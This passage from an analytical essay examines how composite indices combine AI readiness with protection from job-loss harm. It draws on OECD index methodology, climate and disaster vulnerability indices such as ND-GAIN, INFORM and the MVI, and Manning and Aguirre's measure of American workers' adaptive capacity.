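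If the IMF's index is meant only to measure readiness to adopt AI, readers who treat it as a measure of safety have misused it, but retraining and social protection don't obviously belong in it. If it is also meant to show how well a country would handle harm from AI, these two indicators are too few.

The IMF's own advice depends on telling the two capacities apart. When the IMF launched the index, Melina recommended that advanced economies expand their safety nets, train workers, promote innovation and strengthen regulation, and that emerging and developing economies start with digital infrastructure and digital training. A finance ministry can't tell from its country's overall score which advice fits. The four dimension scores help with infrastructure but not with safety nets, because the human capital score averages social protection and retraining with nine other indicators, including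 the number of science graduates. A low human capital score could therefore mean too few engineers or too little unemployment insurance. The IMF has the figures that would show which, and it provides the index's data on request.

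## What happens when benefit and harm are added into one score

The IMF combined its 29 indicators in the usual way. The standard guide to the method is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook has ten steps, and four of them matter most when a score mixes gains with protection from harm:

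1. Write a framework. The makers define what they want to measure, and what its parts are, before they look at which data they can get.
2. Rescale the indicators.
3. Choose weights and combine the weighted figures, usually by adding them up.
4. Test the result by making other reasonable choices and seeing how far the rankings move.

The remaining steps cover choosing data, filling gaps, studying correlations, breaking the score back down into its parts, comparing it with other measures and presenting it. On the framework, the handbook warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". It says indices of e-business readiness, predecessors of today's AI indices, might be very subjective because research in the field was still young.

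### Two countries with the same average

In an invented example of the third step, Country A scores 0.90 for capacity to benefit and 0.20 for protection from harm, which here means support for people who lose their work. Country B scores 0.55 on both.

Suppose capacity is measured only by broadband subscriptions, on a scale from 0 to 50 per 100 people, and protection only by the share of an old wage that unemployment insurance pays, on a scale from 0 to 80%. A then has 45 subscriptions per 100 people and pays laid-off workers 16% of their old wage. B has 27.5 subscriptions per 100 people and pays 44%.

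| How the scores are combined | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
| Average, 60% of the weight on capacity | 0.62 | 0.55 | A |
| Average, 40% of the weight on capacity | 0.48 | 0.55 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.55 | B |

*Invented figures.*

Under equal weights, country A gets a middling score. Its finance minister may therefore pay for more broadband, although A already has nearly the most in the world, and its labour minister gets no warning that laid-off workers would have to live on 16% of their wages.

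The two countries' data are the same in every row, but their ranking depends on how the score is calculated. With 60% of the weight on capacity, A leads. The finance minister can announce a success, and a labour minister who wants money for unemployment insurance has to argue against a good ranking. With 40%, B leads, which helps the labour minister but may persuade the finance minister that A is behind on technology. The geometric mean puts A further behind, and both ministers can see that something is wrong but not what it is.

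### A weight is a rate of exchange

In an average, a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another, a property called *compensability*. The weights set how much gain is needed to offset a given loss. Most people instead read a weight as a statement of importance, so they take a 60% weight on capacity to mean that capacity matters more.

With equal weights, a gain of 0.10 on capacity offsets a loss of 0.10 on protection. In the example's units, five more broadband subscriptions per 100 people offset a cut in unemployment insurance worth 8% of a worker's previous wage. With 60% of the weight on capacity, about 3.3 subscriptions offset the same cut, and with 40% it takes 7.5. Anyone who publishes the average has chosen a rate like these, though few governments would defend any of them in public.

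Rescaling also changes how much broadband it takes to offset a cut in insurance, even if the weights stay the same. If the leading country doubled its broadband to 100 subscriptions per 100 people, raising another country's broadband score by 0.10 would take ten more subscriptions per 100 people instead of five, so offsetting the same cut in insurance would take twice as much broadband.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose capacity scores ran from 0.10 to 0.90 across the world, while protection scores all fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The ranking would follow capacity almost entirely, even though each part had half the weight.

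The geometric mean makes it harder for a high score on one part to offset a low score on the other. For two parts, it multiplies the scores and takes the square root, so A gets √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.42. Raising A's protection from 0.20 to 0.30 would lift its score to 0.52, while raising its capacity from 0.90 to 1.00 would lift it only to 0.45. Under the ordinary average, either improvement alone would give 0.60. The OECD handbook points out that a geometric mean therefore gives countries a stronger reason to work on their weakest areas.

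It doesn't solve the problem, though. A country with perfect capacity and protection of only 0.30 would still tie with B. Country C, the mirror image of A, has 0.20 for capacity and 0.90 for protection. It scores 0.42, the same as A, although C needs broadband and A needs unemployment insurance.

Multiplying also produces odd trade-offs for poor countries. If a country with almost no broadband and a capacity of 0.05 raised its protection from 0.30 to 0.40, its score would rise by about 0.02. The same reform would add about 0.06 in a country with a capacity of 0.55. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion 2012) found this effect in the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy and switched to multiplication in 2010. Under the new formula, an extra year of life was worth about 50 cents of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the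 richest countries. The UN probably did not intend this.

The handbook describes a third approach, which removes compensation altogether. It compares countries in pairs and gives each country the weights of the indicators on which it leads, regardless of the size of the lead. With equal weights, A and B tie again because each leads on one part. With unequal weights, the country that leads on the heavier part wins. Adding exposure to harm as a third part helps, but three countries can then form a cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

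### Why statistics can't choose the weights

Some index makers try to avoid these judgements by calculating the weights from the data, usually with principal component analysis. This method gives large weights to indicators that rise and fall together and a small weight to one that moves separately. The IMF used it as a check on its own averaging.

Suppose an index has four indicators: broadband, digital skills, spending on cloud computing, and unemployment insurance. The first three have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and insurance has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. Under the handbook's procedure, each of the three technology indicators gets about 31% of the weight, and unemployment insurance gets about 7%. Insurance gets so little weight because the other indicators predict it poorly, yet it is the most useful of the four for finding countries with good networks and poor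 protection.

The OECD handbook says that weights of this kind only correct for overlapping information and don't measure importance. Ravallion argues that they make sense when all the indicators are meant to measure the same hidden thing. For example, when ten agencies rate corruption in one country, agreement between their ratings is a reason to trust them. Broadband and unemployment insurance, by contrast, are not measurements of the same thing. Mazziotta and Pareto (2024) say that an index built with principal components needs a suitable measurement model, meaning an account of how the indicators relate to what the index should measure. They add that teachers of the method and manuals for building indices almost always ignore this requirement.

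Most indicators in AI indices are correlated with national income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that access to electricity, internet access, digital skills and the share of people using AI all rise closely with GDP per capita, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for AI use. *Global Automation Atlas* found a correlation of 0.90 across 117 countries between its own estimate of how often AI is central to the automation feasible in a country and the IMF's Preparedness Index. The correlation fell to 0.42 after adjusting for GDP per capita.

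Giving more weight to indicators that move together will tend to rank countries roughly by income, and finance ministries already have that ranking. The score will make it hard to spot countries that are better or worse protected than their wealth would suggest.

### How far real rankings move

The handbook tests its methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a UN composite of eight indicators such as patents, electricity use and schooling. When five ways of choosing weights were applied to the same data for 23 countries, Finland always ranked first, but Norway ranked anywhere from 5th to 16th.

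A recent AI index has gone through a much larger test. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 135 countries on how well they govern AI. Government policy counts for 60% of the score, enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection for 30%, and the work of civil society groups for 10%. These weights come from an exercise in which the team's own members divided 100 points among the parts.

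The index treats one kind of harm separately. When a government uses AI systems that the team classes as an unacceptable risk, the team multiplies the country's final score by a penalty factor, from 0.96 for one system down to 0.90 for four or more. This is meant to stop good scores elsewhere from fully offsetting the misuse. The idea is sensible, but the penalty is mild. A country with 80 points and four such systems ends up with 72, still ahead of a country with 70 points and none.

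An independent audit then used an adapted version of a JRC tool to recalculate the ranking in 47 ways. Most combined one of seven rescaling methods with one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. Changing the rescaling method made little difference. Equal weights moved some countries considerably, and the geometric mean was among the choices that changed the ranking most, especially when combined with equal weights. Countries at the top and bottom of the ranking barely moved.

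| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

*Selected countries, from Adeleke and colleagues.*

South Africa could rank 48th or 79th on the same evidence. In the linear versions of the index, which are closest to the published method, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that these ranges are too narrow, because they leave out every version that uses the geometric mean, as well as each country's best and worst result.

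They kept the ordinary average for two main reasons. First, AI policy is only a few years old, so many countries score zero on some survey questions, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. The audit reduced this effect by adding 50 points to each part before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 50 afterwards, which would raise country A from 0.42 to 0.49, but the rankings still changed a lot. Second, they argue that letting strengths make up for gaps remains vital while the field is so new and few countries have balanced profiles. They hope to give civil society more than 10% of the weight once the data improve.

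This is a fair defence for an index of policy, where a zero often means that a government hasn't started yet, but it works less well for a score that mixes gains and protection. A zero for unemployment insurance shows what will happen to people laid off next month, and an average can hide it from the readers who most need to know.

Index makers often answer such doubts by reporting that two versions of their index are highly correlated. Ravallion shows that highly correlated versions can still allocate money very differently. The World Bank allocates cheap loans to poor countries partly by a composite rating of their policies, with extra weight on governance. He found a correlation of 0.96 between this rating and an equally weighted version. But loans rise very steeply with the rating, so of 77 countries, the extra weight on governance gave 16 at least 20% more money than equal weights would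 have, and 15 at least 20% less.

### The case for one number

There are good arguments for single scores. Ministers, journalists and voters will read one ranking but not 29 columns. A ranking puts a neglected subject on the political agenda and lets citizens ask why their country is behind its neighbours. Averaging can also cancel some of the errors in individual indicators. The OECD handbook lists most of these benefits, and Ravallion agrees that the Human Development Index helped draw attention to health and education when policy debates gave them too little weight.

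Martin Ravallion objects to what he calls "mashup" indices, composites whose makers can choose the variables and weights freely, limited only by the available data. GDP is also a composite, but it weights goods by their market prices, and economists have a theory of what those prices mean. No market price or theory yet determines how to weight broadband against unemployment insurance, so AI readiness indices fit his description well. He asks makers to explain what they are measuring, reveal the trade-offs, show how robust the rankings are and say what a government should do with them.

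The best argument for a single score is probably that it puts pressure on governments, but that pressure can also lead to reforms that do little beyond raising the score. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking was mentioned over 7,000 times in Google News, and its makers said that a single ranking "creates pressure to reform". Ravallion recalls a cabinet minister whose president had ordered him to do something quickly about the country's low ranking. The minister picked the key indicators, changed a few laws and improved the ranking markedly. He admitted that the reforms would probably do little for the country's development. This is only an anecdote, but country A's government would face the same temptation. If laying cable is easier than reforming unemployment insurance, the government can raise its equal-weight average just as well by laying cable.

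Ravallion's other argument is about where to send help, and the invented countries illustrate it. Suppose a development bank has one programme that builds networks and another that sets up unemployment insurance. A, B and C all score 0.55 on the equal-weight average, which gives the bank no reason to treat them differently. If it saw the two scores separately, it would send the insurance programme to A and the network programme to C.

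He would keep composites, but asks for clearer warnings and for websites that let readers change the weights. Publishers can also show the component scores separately. The OECD's newer index of AI policy supplies five component scores for 38 countries, and *Who Can Change Course?* compares each score with the median for that component instead of adding the five together. Readers can then see where a country is behind.

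Averaging is easier to defend when all the indicators contribute to one quantity, such as capacity to benefit. Electricity, internet access and digital skills all help people use AI, so it makes sense to combine them in one score. An ordinary average still overstates capacity when one of them is missing, because fast broadband can't make up for a power cut.

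## How climate, disaster and development indices treat vulnerability and resilience

Researchers who study floods, droughts and debt crises faced this problem long before anyone scored countries on AI. A single score can make a country that lies below sea level behind excellent dykes look the same as one that has few floods but no means of dealing with them. Index makers in these fields have tried several ways to separate the threat from the protection, though most still combine the two in a headline number.

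### What counts as vulnerability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has changed its definition of vulnerability. The definition in its 2007 assessment combined exposure (the kind, size and speed of climate change a place faces), sensitivity (how strongly the change affects the place) and adaptive capacity (the place's ability to adjust). Under that definition, a fishing village could become more vulnerable because scientists raised their forecast of sea-level rise, even if nothing in the village had changed.

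In a 2012 special report on extreme events and disasters, and again in its 2014 assessment, the IPCC removed exposure from its definition of vulnerability. Vulnerability now means a propensity to suffer harm, which includes sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt. The IPCC also split the old idea of exposure into hazard, which is the storm or drought itself, and exposure, which is the presence of people and property where it could strike. Risk comes from hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. The World Bank uses this framework to estimate how many people are at high risk from climate-related hazards.

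The 2012 report brought together two groups who defined vulnerability differently. Many climate researchers started from a forecast and treated vulnerability as the damage that would remain after people adapted. Disaster specialists had long argued that a flood becomes a disaster because of poverty, bad housing and weak government, which exist before the water rises. Separating vulnerability from the physical event directs attention to those conditions, which a government can improve even though it can't control the weather.

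Writers on AI who define vulnerability as high exposure to harm combined with low adaptive capacity are closer to the IPCC's 2007 usage than to its newer one. In the newer usage, Norland's three million clerks and three months of benefits would both be part of its risk. AI exposure scores also combine what the technology can do with how many people do that kind of work, which the IPCC now separates. A more capable model therefore raises Norland's AI exposure even if the number of clerks there stays the same.

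### Subtracting, multiplying and squaring

The University of Notre Dame in the United States publishes a climate index known as ND-GAIN, short for the Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative. Chen, Noble and colleagues (2024), in *University of Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative Country Index Technical Report*, describe its 45 indicators. Thirty-six measure vulnerability in areas such as food, water and health, with equal numbers for exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity, as in the IPCC's 2007 definition. The other nine measure readiness, which here means the ability to attract investment and turn it into protection against climate change. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the headline score is:

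ND-GAIN score = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

Subtracting vulnerability from readiness in this formula is equivalent to taking the equal-weight average of readiness and (1 − vulnerability) and multiplying by 100. The score therefore does not keep the two apart. A country with 0.6 on both gets 50, and so does a country with 0.4 on both.

Chen and colleagues also plot the two scores against each other, which preserves the information that the headline score removes. They divide the chart at the medians. If both medians were 0.5, the first country would fall among those with great challenges that are adopting solutions, and the second among those with few present challenges and time to get ready.

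The INFORM Risk Index, from the European Commission and a group of UN and humanitarian agencies, rates 191 countries from 0 to 10 on their risk of a humanitarian crisis. The European Commission's *INFORM Risk Methodology* gives this formula:

risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

Vulnerability here describes the strength of individuals and households, and coping capacity describes institutions and infrastructure. Multiplying the three parts makes the risk zero if any one of them is zero. This makes sense for disasters, because a cyclone that crosses an empty island harms nobody.

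That rule is doubtful for the third part, though. Under it, a country with a perfect ability to cope and recover would have no risk, although a cyclone could still kill people before help reached them. If Norland had perfect unemployment insurance, the formula would put its risk from AI at zero even if every clerk lost her job.

Even readers of a pure risk index can mistake what it measures. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) reports the country's INFORM score of 5.3 and explains that the index measures risk. But the headline presents 46th place out of 191 as an achievement, when it means that only 45 countries have a higher risk.

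The UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI) uses a third method. It has two pillars, structural vulnerability to outside shocks and lack of structural resilience, and each covers economic, environmental and social factors. In the United Nations' *High level panel on the development of a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024), the panel explains why it rejected the two usual averages. An ordinary average would let low social vulnerability make up for high vulnerability to natural hazards. A geometric mean can't handle zeros, and rescaling gives the lowest country on every indicator a zero. The panel chose the quadratic mean:

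MVI = √((structural vulnerability² + lack of structural resilience²) / 2)

Squaring makes the worse score count for more. The panel's example combines two environmental threats, drylands and low-lying coasts, and countries tend to have a lot of one or the other. A country with 80 for drylands and 0 for coasts would get 40 from an ordinary average and about 57 from the quadratic mean.

Suppose Delta scores 0.80 for threat and 0.20 for lack of protection, while Upland scores 0.50 on both. The table applies each method to these scores. It treats protection as ND-GAIN's readiness and uses two parts instead of INFORM's three.

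| Method | Index that uses it | Delta | Upland | Country that looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | ND-GAIN (higher is better) | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Multiplication | INFORM (higher is worse) | 40 | 50 | Upland |
| Quadratic mean | MVI (higher is worse) | 58 | 50 | Delta |

*Invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 100.*

Multiplication favours Delta here, although it marked down the uneven country A in the earlier example of broadband and unemployment insurance. A geometric mean leans towards the lowest score, which is a country's weakest point when the scores measure strengths but its safest when they measure dangers. In their *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024), Lagüera González and Smallenbroek explain that INFORM's designers reverse the scores before taking geometric means of indicators, so that the worst figures count most. The published formula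 for the last step does not reverse the scores.

An AI index that copied INFORM's multiplication without considering whether a high score is good or bad could make the countries it was meant to flag look better off than they are. The quadratic mean avoids this, but a low score on one part still partly offsets a high score on the other, so Delta would tie with a country that scored 0.58 on both.

### What a government can change

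Lino Briguglio, a Maltese economist, began with a puzzle about small trading countries. Singapore depends so heavily on foreign trade that a recession abroad hits it hard, yet it is rich. Briguglio called this the Singapore Paradox. In *Economic Vulnerability and Resilience* (2009), Briguglio and colleagues resolved it by scoring two things. Vulnerability is inherent, and comes from features such as openness to trade, reliance on a few exports and dependence on imported food and fuel. Resilience is what policy has built, including stable public finances, efficient markets, good governance and social development. Their idea of risk is:

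risk of harm from outside shocks = inherent exposure − policy-made ability to cope

They sort countries into four groups by vulnerability and resilience scores. Singapore, with high vulnerability and high resilience, is "self-made". A country with little inherent vulnerability but poor policies is a "prodigal son".

The distinction is useful for AI because it is much fairer to hold a labour minister responsible for the short duration of Norland's benefits than for the country's three million clerical jobs.

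The UN panel drew the line more strictly, including only structural factors in its index, meaning those that don't depend on a government's recent choices. To filter out current policy, the index averages most indicators over five years and measures instability over twenty. Each country may write a separate profile covering the resilience that comes from its policies. The panel was strict because of the index's purpose. Small island states had campaigned for an index that would help decide who gets cheap development loans, and if bad policy raised a country's score, a government could qualify for more help by neglecting its own safety net.

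Structural conditions are hard to separate from the effects of policy in practice. The panel left out debt, partly because government borrowing is a policy choice. But it counted years of schooling, child deaths and women's share of seats in parliament as structural, though policy shapes all of them over time. It acknowledged that the share of seats was not the best measure of gender equality, but 31 developing countries had no data for the schooling measure it had wanted. AI index makers would face the same problem with digital skills, which reflect both decades of schooling and recent spending on training.

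ND-GAIN has a simpler way of separating what governments can change from what they can't. Its exposure indicators, which make up a third of the vulnerability score, are projections for the coming decades that adaptation can't alter. The other two-thirds should respond to policy. If a country cut its lack of adaptive capacity from 0.6 to 0.3 in every sector, its vulnerability would fall by 0.1 and its headline score would rise by only 5 points out of 100.

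Governments have been slow to use the more careful design. The UN General Assembly adopted the MVI without a vote in August 2024, but made its use voluntary (IISD, *UN General Assembly Adopts Multidimensional Vulnerability Index*). Eight months later, *Assessment of the UN Development System's consideration of Multidimensional Vulnerability* (Marinescu, 2025) found that no UN organisation was planning its work around the index's definitions, and only the World Health Organization had committed to a pilot. The reasons included the lack of a mandate and low awareness of the index.

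The United Nations' *UN announces new Expert Advisory Panel* (2026) names 15 experts who will oversee the Multi-dimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI), with a first review due in 2028. The United Nations' *Operationalizing the Multi-dimensional Vulnerability Index (MVI)* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, pilots were under way to build the index into one fund's formula for allocating money and to test the country profiles.

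Most countries' scores cluster around the median, so the panel found no obvious cutoff for deciding which ones count as vulnerable, which makes allocation difficult.

### Whether the parts really differ

Two dimensions of an index can have separate names and still be strongly correlated in the data. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined the correlations between INFORM's parts. Vulnerability and lack of coping capacity correlate at 0.77 across countries. The half of the vulnerability dimension that covers poverty, inequality and dependence on aid correlates at 0.90 with lack of coping capacity but only 0.81 with vulnerability itself, so judged by correlation alone, it belongs under lack of coping capacity.

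Because of this high correlation, the national scores are little help to anyone who wants to learn how households and institutions differ. The correlation doesn't prove that the two are the same, since poor countries may have both poor households and weak institutions, and the auditors didn't think it a great concern.

The other half of INFORM's vulnerability dimension covers groups such as refugees, displaced people and the undernourished. It is much more distinct from lack of coping capacity, with a correlation of 0.36, mainly because the number of displaced people has almost no relationship with a country's infrastructure, institutions or general poverty. Similarly, an AI index that counted clerks who have no savings, or who live in towns with one large employer, might provide information that national statistics on income and schooling don't.

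The MVI's two pillars correlate at 0.46, which leaves more room for a country to score differently on each. Its total score has almost no correlation with income per person (−0.10), whereas most AI readiness indices tend to rank countries by wealth. The relationship between MVI score and income is curved, however. Low-income countries average 56.9, upper-middle-income countries 50.8, and high-income countries, which include a number of small islands, 54.8.

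ND-GAIN has the more familiar problem of following income closely. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out GDP per person, because poor countries already score badly on adaptive capacity and readiness and including it would penalize them twice, but the correlation remains. ND-GAIN's *Vulnerability, adjusted for GDP* describes a second version of the index that corrects for this. A regression predicts each country's score from its GDP per person, and the adjusted score is the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Publishers of AI indices could easily do the same with the data they already have. If Norland's safety net were much weaker than those of equally rich countries, an adjusted protection score would show it.

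Chen and colleagues also left losses from recent disasters out of the index so that people could use those losses to check it. AI researchers have been less careful about this. For instance, Mouchel and colleagues fitted one version of their exposure index to Claude usage, so Claude usage cannot be used as an independent test of that version.

No such check will fix ND-GAIN's reliance on the World Bank's Doing Business data for a third of its readiness score. This is the ranking that the cabinet minister in Ravallion's example improved by changing a few laws. The World Bank stopped publishing it in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data, but Chen and colleagues still list it in their 2024 report.

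### Carrying the method over to AI

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Gandhi, Cihon, Larter and Anselmetti, is the most direct attempt to bring these ideas to AI. It takes its three categories, vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, from research on disasters and resilience. Coping capacity concerns the immediate aftermath of a shock, while adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, including ones that make an attack less likely. Adaptive capacity therefore includes both prevention and adjustment, which a study of laid-off clerks would need to separate.

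Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. For example, their scheme uses the number of hospital beds as a sign of vulnerability and the strength of the emergency services as a sign of coping capacity, but a city hit by a chemical attack would need both at the same time.

To avoid the overlap, they considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. They judged this definition analytically precise but hard to put into practice. Exposure to harm is nearly the same idea, so their objection deserves an answer.

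For chemical attacks and cyberattacks they are probably right, since few societies have suffered one without responding. The first step is easier for jobs, because employment statistics and the ILO index together give a rough count of the workers at risk. It is harder to estimate how much income those workers would lose if there were no response. The loss depends on how much demand grows, as at Norland's insurance company, and most records of what happens to laid-off workers come from countries that already give them some help.

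Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. The results show how much depends on the choice of indicator:

| | More reassuring evidence | More worrying evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Health system | Fifth in the world for capacity, on the Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in OECD countries |
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of the UN telecommunications agency's index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required standards in 2024 |

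*Evidence on Australia from the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework. The two figures for hospital beds come from different sources and years.*

A study of how well a society could withstand AI includes an unusual piece of evidence, a B− that Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies when grading it against a NATO standard.

The assessment of Australia's resilience had no total score. It also had no baseline, because it included neither a definition of adequate resilience nor the same data for other countries. Many of its sources were rankings, so the data could show that Australia did better than most countries but not that it was safe. The assessment did identify areas to improve, such as medical stockpiles, the screening of synthetic DNA orders and government cybersecurity. This list is modest, but a minister could act on it, unlike most composite scores.

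The trial covers only deliberate misuse, so it does not show whether the framework would work for job losses. Gandhi and colleagues say the framework should expand to other risks. An attacker's use of AI against a hospital has little in common with an insurer's use of AI to read forms, apart from the technology.

### A flood has no upside

Climate and disaster indices can treat an event such as a flood as pure loss, and assess only how large the loss will be and who can recover, because people whose houses flood don't benefit from the water. ND-GAIN's readiness score measures how well a country could use investment to protect itself, not what it might gain from a warmer climate.

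AI is different because the event that displaces a clerk may also raise output. At Norland's insurer, the software that replaced ten clerks also made policies cheaper and raised sales. Suppose a neighbouring country had the same job losses and unemployment benefits, but its insurers kept their prices high and sold no more policies. Each of these indices, applied to AI, would give the two countries the same score.

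The gain matters even to someone who cares only about the clerks, because if Norland's output grows, its government can tax some of the growth to pay for longer benefits. A flood, by contrast, usually shrinks the tax base just when people need help. Whether AI would bring in enough tax revenue to cover the harm it causes depends on where the profits go. If the software company is abroad and the insurer's savings leave the country, Norland could be left with the unemployed clerks and very little new revenue.

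Governments also have more influence over AI adoption than over natural hazards such as cyclones, and many subsidise it. INFORM can model hazards separately from social conditions because factors like broadband access don't make earthquakes more likely. With AI, some of those social conditions help create the hazard.

Indices classify internet access differently. The IMF counts it towards preparedness, and ND-GAIN includes digital infrastructure in readiness. INFORM counts internet use as part of coping capacity, since people who are online are easier to warn and help. Gandhi and colleagues put it under vulnerability, because a country that relies on digital services has more to lose in a cyberattack, so Australia's 97.1% internet penetration counts as a weakness. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but none of these indices includes a separate estimate of gains, where internet access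 could also count.

Briguglio's work on trade is the closest parallel to AI. Openness to trade exposes Singapore to recessions abroad, but it also produces much of the country's income. Briguglio and colleagues counted openness as a vulnerability and attributed Singapore's wealth to good policies, so neither of their scores measures the income from trade itself. The IMF's AI index instead counts openness as a strength.

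## Measuring workers' ability to adjust apart from their exposure

Briguglio and colleagues scored a country's vulnerability to trade shocks separately from its resilience. Manning and Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) did much the same for AI and American occupations in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (January 2026). Their paper compares each occupation's AI exposure with an index of how well its workers could cope with losing their jobs. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers.

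The exposure measure uses the β ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", which Manning co-wrote, and the adaptive capacity index excludes those ratings.

### Building the index

Manning and Aguirre chose four characteristics that, according to research on past layoffs, affect how well people recover.

| Component | What it measures in each occupation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Net liquid wealth | The median worker's wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles | Raises it |
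| Skill transferability | How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations | Raises it |
| Labour market density | Workers of all kinds per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | Raises it |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Lowers it |

The measure uses the logarithm of wealth, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. If the median worker in an occupation has nothing or is in debt, it sets wealth to $1. It also uses the logarithm of population density, to keep a few very crowded cities from dominating.

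Skill transferability is the most complicated component. Manning and Aguirre compare the O\*NET ratings of every pair of occupations and get a similarity score for each pair. They then average these scores, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the US government expects to grow by 2034:

transferability = sum of (employment × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (employment × (1 + growth))

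Suppose a secretary could move only into reception work or nursing, and each employs 100 people. Reception work has a similarity of 0.9 to her job but will shrink by 10%. Nursing has a similarity of 0.4 and will grow by 10%. Her transferability is (0.9 × 90 + 0.4 × 110) / 200, or about 0.63. Without the growth forecasts it would be 0.65.

The four components have different units, so Manning and Aguirre cap the most extreme values and then convert each component to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations an occupation lies from the average. They reverse the sign for age, average the four z-scores with equal weights, and rank the results. Suppose an occupation is 0.9 standard deviations below average on wealth, 0.4 below on transferability and 0.3 below on density, and its share of older workers is 1.2 above average. Its mean z-score is −0.7. If 14% of American workers are in occupations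 with lower means, the occupation scores 0.14.

The index is a composite, so a young workforce can offset low savings, but all four components concern recovery from a layoff. The index leaves out government policy, so if Norland tripled its unemployment benefits, the scores of its occupations would stay the same. This omission matters little for comparing occupations within one country, but it means the index can't show whether a government has prepared for layoffs.

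### What happened after past layoffs

Savings mostly protect people's living standards while they look for work. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, Chetty (2008) found that laid-off workers with more savings could search for longer and had less financial distress. Evidence that money leads to a better job is weaker. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not meaningfully raise their later wages. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), however, found that losing a job made workers 19% less likely to be in permanent employment within a year, and that this setback was much smaller for those who received a lump sum.

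Older workers clearly do worse after losing a job. Farber (2017) found that Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. The evidence on young workers is mixed, and Bartal and colleagues (2025) found that losses are largest for the youngest and oldest workers. The main version of the index measures age only by the share of workers aged 55 or over, so an occupation full of 23-year-olds gets a very good age score. This is awkward because the best evidence of harm from AI so far is for workers aged 22 to 25. Manning and Aguirre tried other age measures and say their main findings largely held.

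Workers who lose their jobs recover better where there are more jobs nearby. Bleakley and Lin (2012) found that workers displaced by plant closures were less likely to have to change occupation in denser areas. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues (2024) found that density was among the best predictors of how much income people lost. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) estimate that a 10-point increase in skill transferability reduces earnings losses by 1% to 4%.

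These effects differ in size and in kind, which makes equal weights hard to justify. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a comment on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper, Papanikolaou (2025) suggested basing the weights on evidence of how much each characteristic helps people withstand displacement. Manning and Aguirre kept equal weights for simplicity and transparency. Papanikolaou also wanted a version that includes home equity, since a house is the main form of saving for many families.

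### Who could adjust

AI exposure and adaptive capacity have a correlation of 0.50, so workers in exposed occupations are usually better placed to recover than other workers. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, Manning and Aguirre found that 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If the two measures were unrelated, those figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

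Managers and professionals average 0.73 on adaptive capacity, compared with 0.36 for office and administrative support workers, who also have the highest exposure of any major group. The 6.1 million people with high exposure and low adaptive capacity all work in ten occupations, and 4.2 million of them are general office clerks or secretaries. Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings Institution summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026).

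They are spread across the country, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in 90% of metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The shares are highest in state capitals and college towns such as Springfield, Illinois, and Laramie, Wyoming, where government offices and universities employ many clerks. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is only 2.9%.

The index separates web developers from clerical workers, although the ILO puts web developers and typists in the same exposure gradient. Web developers score 0.97 for adaptive capacity and secretaries score 0.14, so if AI eliminated both jobs, the secretaries would probably need far more help.

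Most of the reassuring correlation comes from savings. Wealth has a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, compared with 0.43 for density and 0.23 for skill transferability. Age works slightly in the other direction, because exposed occupations have more workers over 55. Based on the correlations Manning and Aguirre publish, the average of these three other components has a correlation of only about 0.30 with exposure. So the 26.5 million are better placed largely because they have savings. Savings would help them pay the rent, but the research on severance pay gives little reason to expect that savings would also help them get well-paid new jobs.

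### A single vulnerability score

Manning and Aguirre also combine the two measures into one number:

vulnerability = √((1 − adaptive capacity) × exposure)

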